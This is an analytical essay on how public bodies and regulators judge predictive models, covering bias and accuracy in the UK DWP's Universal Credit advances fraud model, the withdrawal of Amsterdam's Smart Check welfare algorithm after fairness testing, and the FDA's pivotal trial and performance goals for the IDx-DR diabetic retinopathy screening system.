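The figure of 49 concerns only 0.1% of the requests, because few people over 66 can claim Universal Credit, so the result for people aged 55 to 65 matters more. The model referred them 2.8 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and the referrals were correct little more than half as often. An honest person aged 55 to 65 was therefore at least 2.8 times as likely as an honest person aged 35 to 44 to have an advance delayed unnecessarily.

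DWP treats a disparity as a "good" outcome if a group's flag rate and the share of its flags that are correct are both higher or both lower than the comparison group's. By that test, the model passes for couples and for people with an illness, and fails for non-UK nationals and for everyone over 45. I don't think the test is sensible. A flag on a couple was only a quarter as likely to be correct as a flag on a single person, yet DWP counts this as a success because couples were also flagged slightly less often. If 20% of flags on single people were correct, the model would flag four honest people for each fraud among single people, and about 20 for each fraud among couples.

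The model's result for non-UK nationals received a failing grade, but it is ambiguous. The model flagged them more than twice as often as UK nationals, yet caseworkers refused flagged people from both groups at about the same rate. This could mean that the model correctly found proportionately more fraud among non-UK nationals. But caseworkers may have been quicker to refuse people with foreign documents, which would make a biased model look accurate.

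Age was the only legally protected characteristic DWP tested. It did not test race, sex, disability, religion, sexual orientation, pregnancy, marriage or gender reassignment, because fewer than 70% of the people flagged had answered its optional equality questions. DWP states that nationality is not a protected characteristic, although the Equality Act 2010 defines race to include it. The missing answers make testing harder, but DWP could ask a random sample of flagged and unflagged people directly.

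DWP decided to retrain the model and keep using it in the meantime. It gave four grounds: a person always makes the decision, the disparities for couples and illness were consistent, honest people waited only a day longer, and the model found about three times as much fraud as random checks. It published no threshold for any of these figures. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a record published in December 2025 under the government's transparency scheme, states that DWP retrains the model after a "significant reduction in performance", but does not give a figure for that reduction.

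### Human review as the safeguard

DWP calls the human decision "the ultimate safeguard". The argument is that a false positive does little harm if a caseworker catches it, so it is acceptable for the model to produce many of them.

The argument is reasonable up to a point, and DWP has designed the review fairly well. Caseworkers don't see the risk score and aren't told that the model made the referral. They also receive low-risk requests, so they can't safely assume that every case is suspicious. By contrast, the Israeli officers who reviewed people flagged by Lavender spent 20 seconds on each and checked only that the target was a man.

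Experiments suggest that hiding the score is a good idea. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists could see the images and were free to disagree with the suggestions. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell from 82% to under 50%.

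Officials may be no more easily swayed by an algorithm than by a human expert. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group all civil servants. Participants received a prediction that other evidence called into question, and were told that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. They followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person's group, whichever source it came from. The civil servants in the third did not show this pattern, but they took part soon after a Dutch scandal over wrongful accusations of childcare benefit fraud, which may have made them more careful than usual.

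Neither study tested an arrangement like DWP's, in which the reviewer doesn't know that a machine was involved. Hiding the score removes one source of error, but caseworkers still make mistakes, and the base rate of fraud still affects how many of their refusals are wrong. Suppose they see 1,000 flagged requests, of which 90 are fraudulent. If they refuse 90% of the fraudulent requests and 5% of the honest ones, they refuse 81 fraudulent requests and about 46 honest ones, so more than a third of the refusals are wrong.

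DWP would count all 127 as correct referrals, because its reference standard is the caseworker's decision. The same mistakes would occur in the comparison group, so they would probably make the model look less effective relative to random checks. But they would hide the number of honest people refused. DWP could find that number by having a second caseworker re-examine a random sample of refusals without knowing the first decision, but it has not published any such check.

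There is also evidence that DWP staff make this kind of mistake. Civil Service World's *DWP gives back thousands of pounds in wrongly-collected fraud penalties* (2026) reports that the department rescinded almost 200 penalties issued between 2023 and 2025 because of procedural errors and "insufficient evidence". The penalties may have had nothing to do with the model, but they show that having a person make the decision doesn't guarantee that it is sound.

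### Delays and refusals

The harm from a false positive depends on the outcome of human review. If the caseworker approves the request, the person has faced a delay and perhaps a demand for documents. If the caseworker wrongly refuses it, the person may have no money for food or rent until the first regular payment. The refusal doesn't automatically end the main claim, and the person can ask again or appeal, but neither option helps much with urgent bills.

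The two harms call for different tolerances. Say a needless referral costs £40 in staff time and inconvenience, and a missed fraud costs £570, the average advance. By the rule for choosing a cut-off, DWP should refer any request with more than about a 7% chance of being fraudulent. At that threshold, a model could easily be acceptable even if most of its flags were wrong. But leaving an honest person without money for weeks surely does more harm than losing £570 of public funds, so a caseworker should refuse a request only when fraud is much more likely than not.

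DWP's evidence on delay is encouraging but limited. People whom the model flagged and a caseworker then approved waited a median of one day for their money, while those whom no fraud control had flagged got it the same day. A median doesn't show the longest waits, and this one excludes people who gave up when asked for more evidence or were wrongly refused.

The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* describes people aged 45 and over and non-UK nationals as over-referred, and so more likely to have to find and provide additional evidence. This can amount to unequal treatment even if the delays are short and caseworkers decide every case correctly, because the burden falls on people before the decision.

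### Scrutiny in 2026

Parliament's Public Accounts Committee had already concluded that DWP "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning", and DWP responded by promising to publish its analysis of bias, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. The 2025 assessment was the first detailed one it published. In 2026 the committee complained about transparency across the whole government. Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs* reports that departments had published only 125 transparency records for their algorithms, and that only 11 of these mentioned fraud as of February. In its record for the advances model, DWP withholds how many requests the model flags, what data it trained the model on and how much. Some secrecy makes sense, since fraudsters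 could exploit a list of features or the exact cut-off, but it is harder to see how they could exploit the model's precision.

The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, looked into the model's treatment of foreign nationals and closed its inquiry in August. In *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA accepted, on the basis of confidential evidence, DWP's assurance that nationality "is not a risk factor in the model". That may well be true, but a model can refer foreign nationals 2.27 times as often without using nationality, if it uses features that correlate with being new to the country.

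In October an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year, what share were upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that DWP does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and it included none of the rates. That answer holds only if a caseworker's review of a suspicious request does not count as an investigation, and claimants waiting for payment may not see the difference.

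DWP is extending the approach. The National Audit Office reported in 2025 that four more models were in development, three of them aimed at undeclared earnings from self-employment, savings and partners. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that DWP was testing a model to choose existing claims for its Targeted Case Reviews, again with staff making every decision. This time there is a figure to compare the model with. In 2024–25, before the test, reviewers found errors in 20% of the claims they checked, compared with the 24% DWP had expected, according to the National Audit Office.

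## Amsterdam's test and withdrawal of Smart Check

DWP kept using a model with known disparities while retraining it. Amsterdam had a similar problem in 2023 and withdrew its model after one live pilot. The model, Smart Check, scored applications for welfare benefits and flagged those that seemed worth investigating. The city tested it for bias before and during the pilot, compared it with caseworkers, and ran journalists' tests on its data. But the city never said how large a difference between groups it would accept.

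### The model and its aims

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to the city's investigators. The investigators can request bank records, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced, and payments may be late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

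Smart Check was meant to take over the first screening. According to internal city documents cited in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by investigative journalists, the city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, reject a higher share of those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than its caseworkers. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year. It also hoped to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the project's purpose as preventing such debts rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible.

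The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that learns a separate contribution for each feature and adds them up, so staff can see what raised or lowered a score. Smart Check had 15 features, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to leave out stand-ins for them such as postcodes. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) warns that removing a sensitive feature often changes little, because other features carry the same information.

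An employee decided whether each application that scored above 0.56 needed investigating. If it did, a second employee investigated it and a third made the final decision, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the model in the Algorithm Register.

### A cut-off from the wrong base rate

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. Caseworkers had decided whom to investigate, so any prejudice in their choices could pass into the model. The city also admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation.

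More than half of the training cases had that label, but the city's staff normally flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population. A model trained on those cases will overestimate risk in that population unless someone corrects its scores.

Elkan's formula for a changed base rate gives a rough estimate of the error. A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 56 to 44, or 1.27. If half of the training cases were worth investigating but only 7% of applicants are, the formula multiplies those odds by 7/93, which gives odds of 0.096, or a probability of about 9%. To flag only people with at least a 56% chance of being worth investigating, the city would have needed a cut-off of about 0.94.

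Flagging at a 56% probability implies that a needless investigation is slightly worse than a missed case, while flagging at 9% implies that a missed case is about ten times as bad as a needless investigation. The second weighting is odd because the city wanted to investigate fewer people.

The real error was probably smaller. The formula assumes that people who didn't need investigating looked the same in both populations, but those in the training data had all seemed suspicious enough to investigate, so ordinary applicants would tend to get lower scores. The 7% is also only the share that caseworkers flagged, and they presumably missed some cases. Even so, an institution should check how many ordinary applicants score above a cut-off taken from such a sample before using it.

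### The test without consequences

The city first tried the model on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Experts re-investigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants, to see which flags were right.

The model wrongly selected people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens. It wrongly selected people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women.

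The city then took the unusual step of measuring its caseworkers in the same way. They erred in the opposite direction from the model and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Without this comparison, Amsterdam would have known that its model was biased but not that its existing process was too. Overall, though, Lighthouse Reports found the model more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were. Michigan and the Israeli army have published no such comparison for their systems.

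"Wrongly selected" can mean several things. The first four rows below are Lighthouse Reports' measures for the original model, and the last two are derived from them.

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
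| Base rate (worth investigating) | 59.7% | 47.0% |
| Sensitivity | 59% | 44% |

The third row is the first multiplied by the second. Of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, the model flagged about 530, and a third of those flags, or 177, were wrong. Of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, it flagged 346, and 137 of those flags were wrong.

The third and fourth rows are both based on the number of people wrongly flagged. The wrongly flagged share is that number divided by the whole group, and the false positive rate is that number divided by those who were not worth investigating. Dividing the share by the rate therefore gives the proportion of the group who were not worth investigating. For non-Dutch applicants that is 17.68/43.88, or 40.3%, so the base rate was 59.7%. For Dutch applicants it is 13.70/25.86, or 53.0%, so the base rate was 47.0%.

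The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on three of the four measures. The fourth, the share of flags that were mistaken, was worse for Dutch applicants, so both defenders and critics of the model could have cited a correct figure.

Lighthouse Reports doesn't state which data the figures come from. Base rates around one half suggest that they come from the training data, but non-Dutch applicants were wrongly flagged 1.29 times as often as Dutch ones, which matches the 30% gap in the test on recent applications. The figures are useful for comparing measures, but not for estimating how many people in Amsterdam file faulty applications.

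### Why the measures cannot all be equal

Two theorems show that, in nearly all real cases, no model can be equally fair by every measure, so the city probably could not have built one.

The simpler one is in Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). It rests on an identity that holds for any classifier and any group, with b for the base rate:

false positive rate = b / (1 − b) × (1 − precision) / precision × sensitivity

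If two groups have the same precision and sensitivity, the last two factors are equal, so the false positive rates can differ only through the base-rate odds, b / (1 − b). If the base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ too, unless the classifier never wrongly flags anyone.

In Amsterdam's figures, the base-rate odds are 1.48 for non-Dutch applicants and 0.89 for Dutch ones. A model with equal precision and sensitivity for both groups would therefore have a false positive rate 1.67 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. The actual ratio was 1.70, so most of the gap that looks like bias in the model would have appeared in any such model.

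Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a score used in American courts to predict who will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had shown that the score's error rates differed between Black and white defendants. Chouldechova confirmed this, and also found that COMPAS had about the same precision for both groups at most of its high-risk cut-offs.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan published the other theorem in 2016. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) notes that the two results were proved independently. Kleinberg and colleagues studied the scores before anyone chooses a cut-off. They set three conditions: calibrated scores in each group, the same average score for true cases in both groups, and the same average score for non-cases in both groups.

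The proof can be given in a few lines. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, b. Call the average score of true cases x and that of non-cases y. In each group,

bx + (1 − b)y = b

If x and y are the same in both groups and b is not, the only solution is x = 1 and y = 0. The model would have to be perfect, giving every true case a score of 1 and everyone else 0. When base rates differ, any imperfect model fails at least one of the three conditions, and moving the cut-off doesn't change that.

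Both theorems take the base rates as given, whether the recorded difference between groups is real or the result of prejudice. Amsterdam's base rates came from staff's judgements about which applications deserved investigation. If staff were too quick to label foreigners' applications this way, the true base rates may have been closer together, and some flags counted as correct were mistakes.

### The city's choice and the repair

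Amsterdam decided to equalise the third row, the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the harm of needless investigations evenly. It considered using the share of flags that were wrong, but argued that this reflected only the model's efficiency, not its impact on vulnerable groups. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* similarly suggests that equal precision tends to matter more to the decision-maker, and equal error rates more to applicants.

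The city's measure is easier to calculate because it requires checking only the flagged applications, whereas the false positive rate also requires knowing the truth about the unflagged ones.

Comparing the number of wrongly flagged applicants per 1,000 in each group doesn't quite fit the city's reason for choosing that measure. Suppose the city had cut the number for non-Dutch applicants from 177 to 137, the same as for Dutch applicants, without losing any correct flags. A non-Dutch person whose application was in order would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch person in the same position. This is because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants had applications that were in order, so the same number of wrong flags was spread over fewer people. Equal false positive rates would have protected innocent applicants more directly.

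The same change would have widened the gap in precision. Of the flags on non-Dutch applicants, 28% would have been wrong, compared with 40% for Dutch applicants. Similarly, when the city repaired the model, the gap in false positives shrank, but the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially.

Lighthouse Reports calls this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed when base rates differ, which goes further than the theorems. They rule out equality on all the measures at once, but they don't imply that every improvement on one makes another worse. If the city had discarded 41% of the flags on non-Dutch applicants at random, the false positive rates would have been equal. The share of wrong flags would have stayed at 33%, and the gap in flagging rates would have fallen from 18 percentage points to 3. However, the model would have missed more cases, with its sensitivity for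 non-Dutch applicants dropping from 59% to 35%. The city would also have been openly treating people differently by nationality.

Amsterdam reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. Among cases labelled worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the remaining cases, it did the reverse.

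In an invented example, 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 40 of 100 Western cases are labelled worth investigating. Among the non-Western cases, those 60 get a weight of 0.83 each and the other 40 get 1.25. Among the Western cases, the 40 labelled worth investigating get 1.25 each and the other 60 get 0.83. Each group now counts as 50 cases worth investigating and 50 not, so inferring who is probably foreign no longer helps the model predict the label.

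This is a good remedy if the difference in labels came from prejudice. If the difference was real, removing it from the training data makes the model less accurate for both groups. The city had no independent way to know which was the case.

After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. The gap between men and women remained, since the city had corrected only for nationality. Full-time parents, who already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, were worse off than before. A spokesperson later confirmed that the city's bias analysis did not consider whether applicants had children.

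In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved of the project. The city announced in its Algorithm Register entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic.

### The live pilot

Lighthouse Reports says the live pilot ran from June to August 2023, but according to the city's own accounts it started in April. During the pilot, Smart Check scored real applications, and a flag could lead to an investigation.

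Smart Check scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408, or 26%, according to *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* (Çapkurt, 2025). Çapkurt, a legal scholar at Leiden University, is also vice-chair of the commission that had approved the project. At the 7% rate, caseworkers would have flagged about 110. Not all 408 people faced a full investigation, because staff first reviewed each flagged application using a six-question checklist. The city had designed the checklist to stop staff from simply agreeing with the model.

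The bias had changed direction, and the model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Caseworkers had also been too quick to flag women and Dutch applicants.

Nobody has fully explained the reversal. The 2023 applicants may have differed from those of 2021. Different people also judged the flags, with experts re-investigating them in the first test and staff screening them with a checklist in the pilot. If the city tested the repaired model on the same applications that had revealed the original bias, the repair would have looked better there than on new ones.

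The gap could also be due to chance. The published accounts don't give the counts behind the 22%, but if half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants, a 22% gap means it wrongly flagged about 16.5% of women and 13.5% of men. With 791 people in each group, the 95% interval for that difference of 3 percentage points runs from about −0.5 to 6.5. The interval includes zero, so a model that was equally likely to wrongly flag men and women could have produced this gap.

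Under the same assumptions, measuring the difference to within one percentage point would require almost 20,000 applications, which would take three to five years to collect at the pilot's pace. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted to continue it for perhaps 12 months, which would have narrowed the margin of error from about 3.5 points to about 2.

Accounts of the model's effectiveness conflict. According to Lighthouse Reports, the number of investigations rose, but the chance that an investigation would find something barely changed. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives. Çapkurt, citing the city's evaluation, also writes that the model selected applications more effectively than staff did.

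If investigations rise and the hit rate stays the same, the number of needless investigations must also rise, so these accounts can't refer to the same count. Perhaps the city counted mistakes after staff screened the 408 flags, while Lighthouse Reports counted them before the screening. The difference matters for judging the model, but it matters less for applicants whom staff cleared within minutes.

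The unchanged hit rate is also evidence in the model's favor, because a screener who flags more people normally has to include weaker cases, which lowers the hit rate. If Smart Check flagged far more people than caseworkers would have and was right equally often, it also found more of the cases that deserved investigation. A higher cut-off might then have given the city the fewer investigations and higher hit rate it wanted. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the cut-off was too low and that raising it would have been easy.

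But the comparison with caseworkers is weak because the model replaced their screening completely during the pilot, so the city could compare it only with their past performance. The city could have sent a random half of the applications to caseworkers and the rest to the model. Fully investigating a random sample of unflagged applications would also have shown what the model missed.

### What outsiders could check

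European privacy law prevented the city from releasing individual applicants' records, so journalists wrote the tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the journalists received the totals. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, by Lighthouse Reports, describes this as the first such arrangement the organisation knew of.

Lighthouse Reports' analysis depends on trust in the city, which could in principle have sent back invented numbers. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of that, and the results largely agreed with the city's unpublished internal reports. A bigger concern was that the city couldn't fully reproduce its own work. It couldn't recreate the original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain, though they supported the same conclusions.

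The totals also covered one characteristic at a time, such as gender or citizenship. They can't show how the model treated, say, foreign women.

### The objections and the decision

That gap was one of the main objections of Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city on its algorithms. He argued that reweighting might reduce the average bias against migrants but leave a bias against migrant women, and that if the city fixed that, the system might still be unfair to migrant women in certain postcodes. The objection is sound, and it gets harder to answer as the groups get smaller, because a pilot with 1,582 applications is barely large enough to compare men with women.

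De Zwart also objected, more basically, that past behaviour does not justify predictions about what a particular person will do. In November 2023 he advised the city to stop, because the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that the model was useful enough to justify that risk.

Amsterdam presented its plan for Smart Check in late 2021 to the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their representatives. In March 2022, long before the pilot, the council said that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It objected to using age as a sign of fraud and to the lack of democratic control. It also considered processing everyone's data disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

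At that rate, about 47 of the pilot's 1,582 applications would have been fraudulent. Even if the model had flagged all of them, at least 88% of its 408 flagged applications would have come from people who had committed no fraud. The council's point about proportionality doesn't depend on bias, so reweighting could not have answered it. The city could reply that it was also looking for honest mistakes, which leave people in debt when the city reclaims the money.

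The city removed age and several other features and went ahead. The council represented the people whom the model's mistakes would harm, and it was the only group consulted before the pilot that opposed the plan. De Koning thought it would never have agreed, because there was "too much emotion" among its members after earlier welfare scandals. Elected city councillors learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin, and nobody asked them to vote on it.

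In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project. The city had made the project conditional on ruling out unintended discrimination "with certainty", but the bias analysis of the pilot was inconclusive. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm that turned out to contain "enormous bias". City councillors accepted his decision the following April. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

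Çapkurt objects that nobody can rule out bias with certainty, and that the real question is how much of it is acceptable. This is statistically correct, because a finite sample can show that a difference is probably smaller than some limit, but not that it is zero. The city set no such limit, so no pilot could have met its condition. With a limit of, say, 3 percentage points, it could have calculated in advance how many applications it needed and known what result would count as a pass.

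Choosing a limit would have been difficult, partly because the law provides little guidance. TU/e's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) notes that lawyers and data scientists are still often unsure how far statistical measures overlap with the legal test for discrimination.

Stopping was still a defensible choice. The city had promised a model that was fairer and more effective than its staff, and the pilot, which affected real applicants, had not clearly shown either. But the city had never required the caseworkers who took over again to meet the condition that Smart Check failed, and its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called the withdrawal "a bit like no decision". Amsterdam has promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 had postponed it several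 times.

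## Accuracy goals for diabetic eye screening

Amsterdam wanted certainty that its model did not discriminate, but never set a passing figure. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell medical devices in the country, discussed the pass marks for a system called IDx-DR with its developer before the trial. IDx-DR examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that is a leading cause of blindness in working-age adults. In April 2018 it became the first AI system that the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a doctor reading the image.

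A member of staff at a primary care clinic takes two photographs of each eye. The software, IDx-DR, checks their quality, looks for signs of disease such as small haemorrhages, and reports whether it has detected "more than mild" retinopathy. If it has, the patient should see an eye specialist; otherwise, the patient should come back for another test later. Malvina Eydelman, the FDA official responsible for eye devices, gave the reason for wanting such a system in Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*: about half of patients do not see their eye doctor every year. The FDA had promised an expedited review, according to the University of Iowa (2018), where the research behind IDx-DR began, and it reached a decision in three months.

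### What the trial had to prove

A performance goal is a minimum accuracy, fixed before a trial, that the developer must show the system exceeds. People usually give IDx-DR's goals as 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity, and those are the only ones in the FDA's decision summary, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*. But the trial paper, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, also gives a lower pair, 75% and 77.5%, and the statistical test used that one. It worked like this:

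1. **Null hypothesis.** The researchers began by assuming that the system was not good enough, with a true sensitivity below 75% or a true specificity below 77.5%. The trial had to rule out both.
2. **Sample size.** They then supposed that the true rates were 85% and 82.5%, and calculated how many people they needed for a good chance of passing. The answer was 149 people with the disease and 682 without it.
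3. **Confidence bound.** After the trial, they calculated a lower bound for each rate, using a method that sets the bound too high in only 2.5% of trials.
4. **Pass or fail.** The system passed if both lower bounds were above the rates in the null hypothesis. One failure would have sunk it.

The standard formula for the second step, with p₀ for the rate to rule out and p₁ for the rate hoped for, is

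n = [(1.96√(p₀(1−p₀)) + z√(p₁(1−p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

where z is 1.04 for an 85% chance of passing and 1.28 for a 90% chance. With 75% and 85%, and z at 1.04, it gives 149. The 682 matches a 90% chance for specificity.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Rate to rule out | 75% | 77.5% |
| Rate hoped for | 85% | 82.5% |
| Correct results | 173 of 198 | 556 of 621 |
| Observed rate | 87.4% | 89.5% |
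| Lower bound | 81.1% | 86.5% |

IDx-DR passed comfortably. The trial's best estimate of its sensitivity was above 85%, but the lower bound was below 85%, so the trial did not establish that the system finds at least 85% of cases. With this many participants, a system that found about 161 of the 198 cases, or 81%, would also have passed. The researchers would have needed roughly 1,900 people with the disease to show that a system with a true sensitivity of 87.4% exceeds 85%.

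Cost may therefore explain a lot about the goals. The FDA's summary and the paper justify the higher pair in the same few words, as reflecting expected enrolment and "regulatory requirements". Neither derives a figure from the harm of a missed case or a needless referral. Abràmoff and colleagues do cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same standard. A minimum of 75% is just above the best of these, though the paper doesn't offer that as the reason. (A trial can also test a system against current practice instead of a fixed goal, as researchers have done in breast screening.)

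Setting a goal beforehand prevents a company from measuring 81% and then claiming that its goal was 75%. The cut-off should also be fixed beforehand, because a company that can move it after seeing the results can make up a shortfall in sensitivity by giving up specificity above its goal. IDx paid for the trial, so an outside firm locked the software, including the cut-off, and denied the company access to the software and the results until the trial ended.

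### The patients and the reference standard

The trial ran at ten primary care practices across the United States from January to July 2017. It enrolled 900 adults with diabetes who had never been diagnosed with retinopathy. The staff who took the photographs had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training, so the trial tested the system with the kind of people who would operate it.

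The reference standard was much more elaborate. Professional photographers took wider, stereoscopic pictures and scanned the retina's layers, and three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing IDx-DR's results. According to Healio's *Artificial intelligence zeroes in on DR* (2018), the organisers raised $22 million to complete the study. An almost identical version of the software had reached 97% sensitivity in the laboratory, where the experts had graded the same pictures as the software. Sensitivity fell to 87% in the trial, which Abràmoff and colleagues attributed to the stricter standard, the novice photographers and the less selected patients.

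Partway through the study, the researchers needed more people with the disease, so they began recruiting patients with poorly controlled blood sugar, a practice called enrichment. These patients made up 319 of the 819 people in the main analysis, and 32% of them had more than mild retinopathy, compared with 19% of the other 500. Including sicker patients can make a system look better or worse than it is, so the protocol included a correction for specificity. The corrected specificity was 90.7%.

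Most of the cases IDx-DR missed were less advanced. It caught 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, and 47 of the 51 identified when layer scans were also used to judge the disease.

### Unreadable images

These rates leave out 33 people whose photographs IDx-DR rejected even after repeated attempts and eye drops to widen the pupils. Ten of the 33 had the disease. A clinic can't leave such patients out, and the rates depend on how one counts them:

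| Unreadable images | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 87.4% (173 of 198) | 89.5% (556 of 621) |
| Counted as failures | 83.2% (173 of 208) | 86.3% (556 of 644) |
| Counted as referrals | 88.0% (183 of 208) | 86.3% (556 of 644) |

If every unreadable image counts as a failure, sensitivity drops below 85%, although the lower bound of the Wilson interval is still 77.5% and the system would still have passed. The third row is closest to the intended use, because under the FDA's label clinics are supposed to retest patients with unreadable images or refer them. Sensitivity then rises slightly, but there are 23 more unnecessary referrals. The second row applies to clinics that send these patients home instead.

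Another 40 people had no complete grading from Wisconsin. When Abràmoff and colleagues assumed that IDx-DR was wrong about all of them, sensitivity fell to 80.7%, which implies that the system had cleared about 16 of the 40. Counting the ten unreadable cases as misses too would lower sensitivity to about 77%, with a lower bound near 71%, and IDx-DR would have failed. This assumption is very harsh, but it shows how much the result depended on a few dozen missing answers.

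The people missing from the main analysis also differed from those in it. Nearly half had a clouded lens or one that the readers couldn't grade, compared with a tenth of those included. Black participants made up 47% of the missing and 28% of the included. By a simple comparison of those two shares, chance would produce a gap this large only about one time in 1,000, though the paper describes the racial difference as not significant.

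### Why a referral can be wrong so often

Of the 238 people IDx-DR flagged in the trial, 173 had the disease, a precision of 73%. The base rate was 24%, partly because of the enrichment, and ordinary clinics often see far fewer cases. In *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Primary Care Real Practice*, published in January 2026, 9.6% of 301 primary care patients had a recorded diagnosis of retinopathy of any severity. In *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care*, from October 2026, doctors found 25 cases that needed referral among 1,051 patients, or 2.4%. With IDx-DR's observed rates, 1,000 patients with readable images would produce:

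| Base rate | Correct referrals | Needless referrals | Missed cases | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87 | 94 | 13 | 48% |
| 2.5% | 22 | 102 | 3 | 18% |

*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* (Kanagasingam, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) reports an Australian trial of a different system in a real clinic. Of the 193 patients tested, only two had disease serious enough to refer. The system found both and wrongly flagged 15 others. Its specificity was 92%, better than IDx-DR's, but its precision was 12%.

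The FDA did not think that needless referrals mattered much. People with diabetes are supposed to have a specialist examine their eyes every year anyway, so the FDA reasoned in its summary that a false positive sends someone to an appointment they should already have had. The examination has some value even for a patient without retinopathy, and it is also a second test before treatment. If specialists wrongly treated 2% of the healthy people sent to them, the 102 needless referrals in the table would lead to about two needless treatments. If the system's positive results led directly to treatment, all 102 people would be treated needlessly. Such a system would need far higher precision, because the treatments include lasers and injections into the eye.

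The argument about missed cases is weaker. The FDA noted that the disease progresses slowly, that later screenings offer another chance to find it, and that patients should still see a specialist as usual. But the case for IDx-DR was that half of them do not, and a negative result may make a patient even less likely to go. Repeating the test soon would not help much either. When IDx had 24 people photographed ten times each, 23 got the same result every time, so the software would probably miss the same eye again until the disease had visibly advanced.

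### Results in ordinary clinics

IDx-DR is now used well beyond the ten trial sites. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, cites the manufacturer's figure of more than 1,000 clinics. Most evidence on accuracy in routine care comes from other products and other countries, so it is more informative about this kind of screening than about IDx-DR.

A 2025 review, *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, describes a Dutch study in which three retinal specialists graded patients' images by two sets of criteria. The same software, IDx-DR, had a sensitivity of 91% by one set and 68% by the other, because the two sets defined a case differently. A sensitivity goal of 75% therefore means little without a named reference standard.

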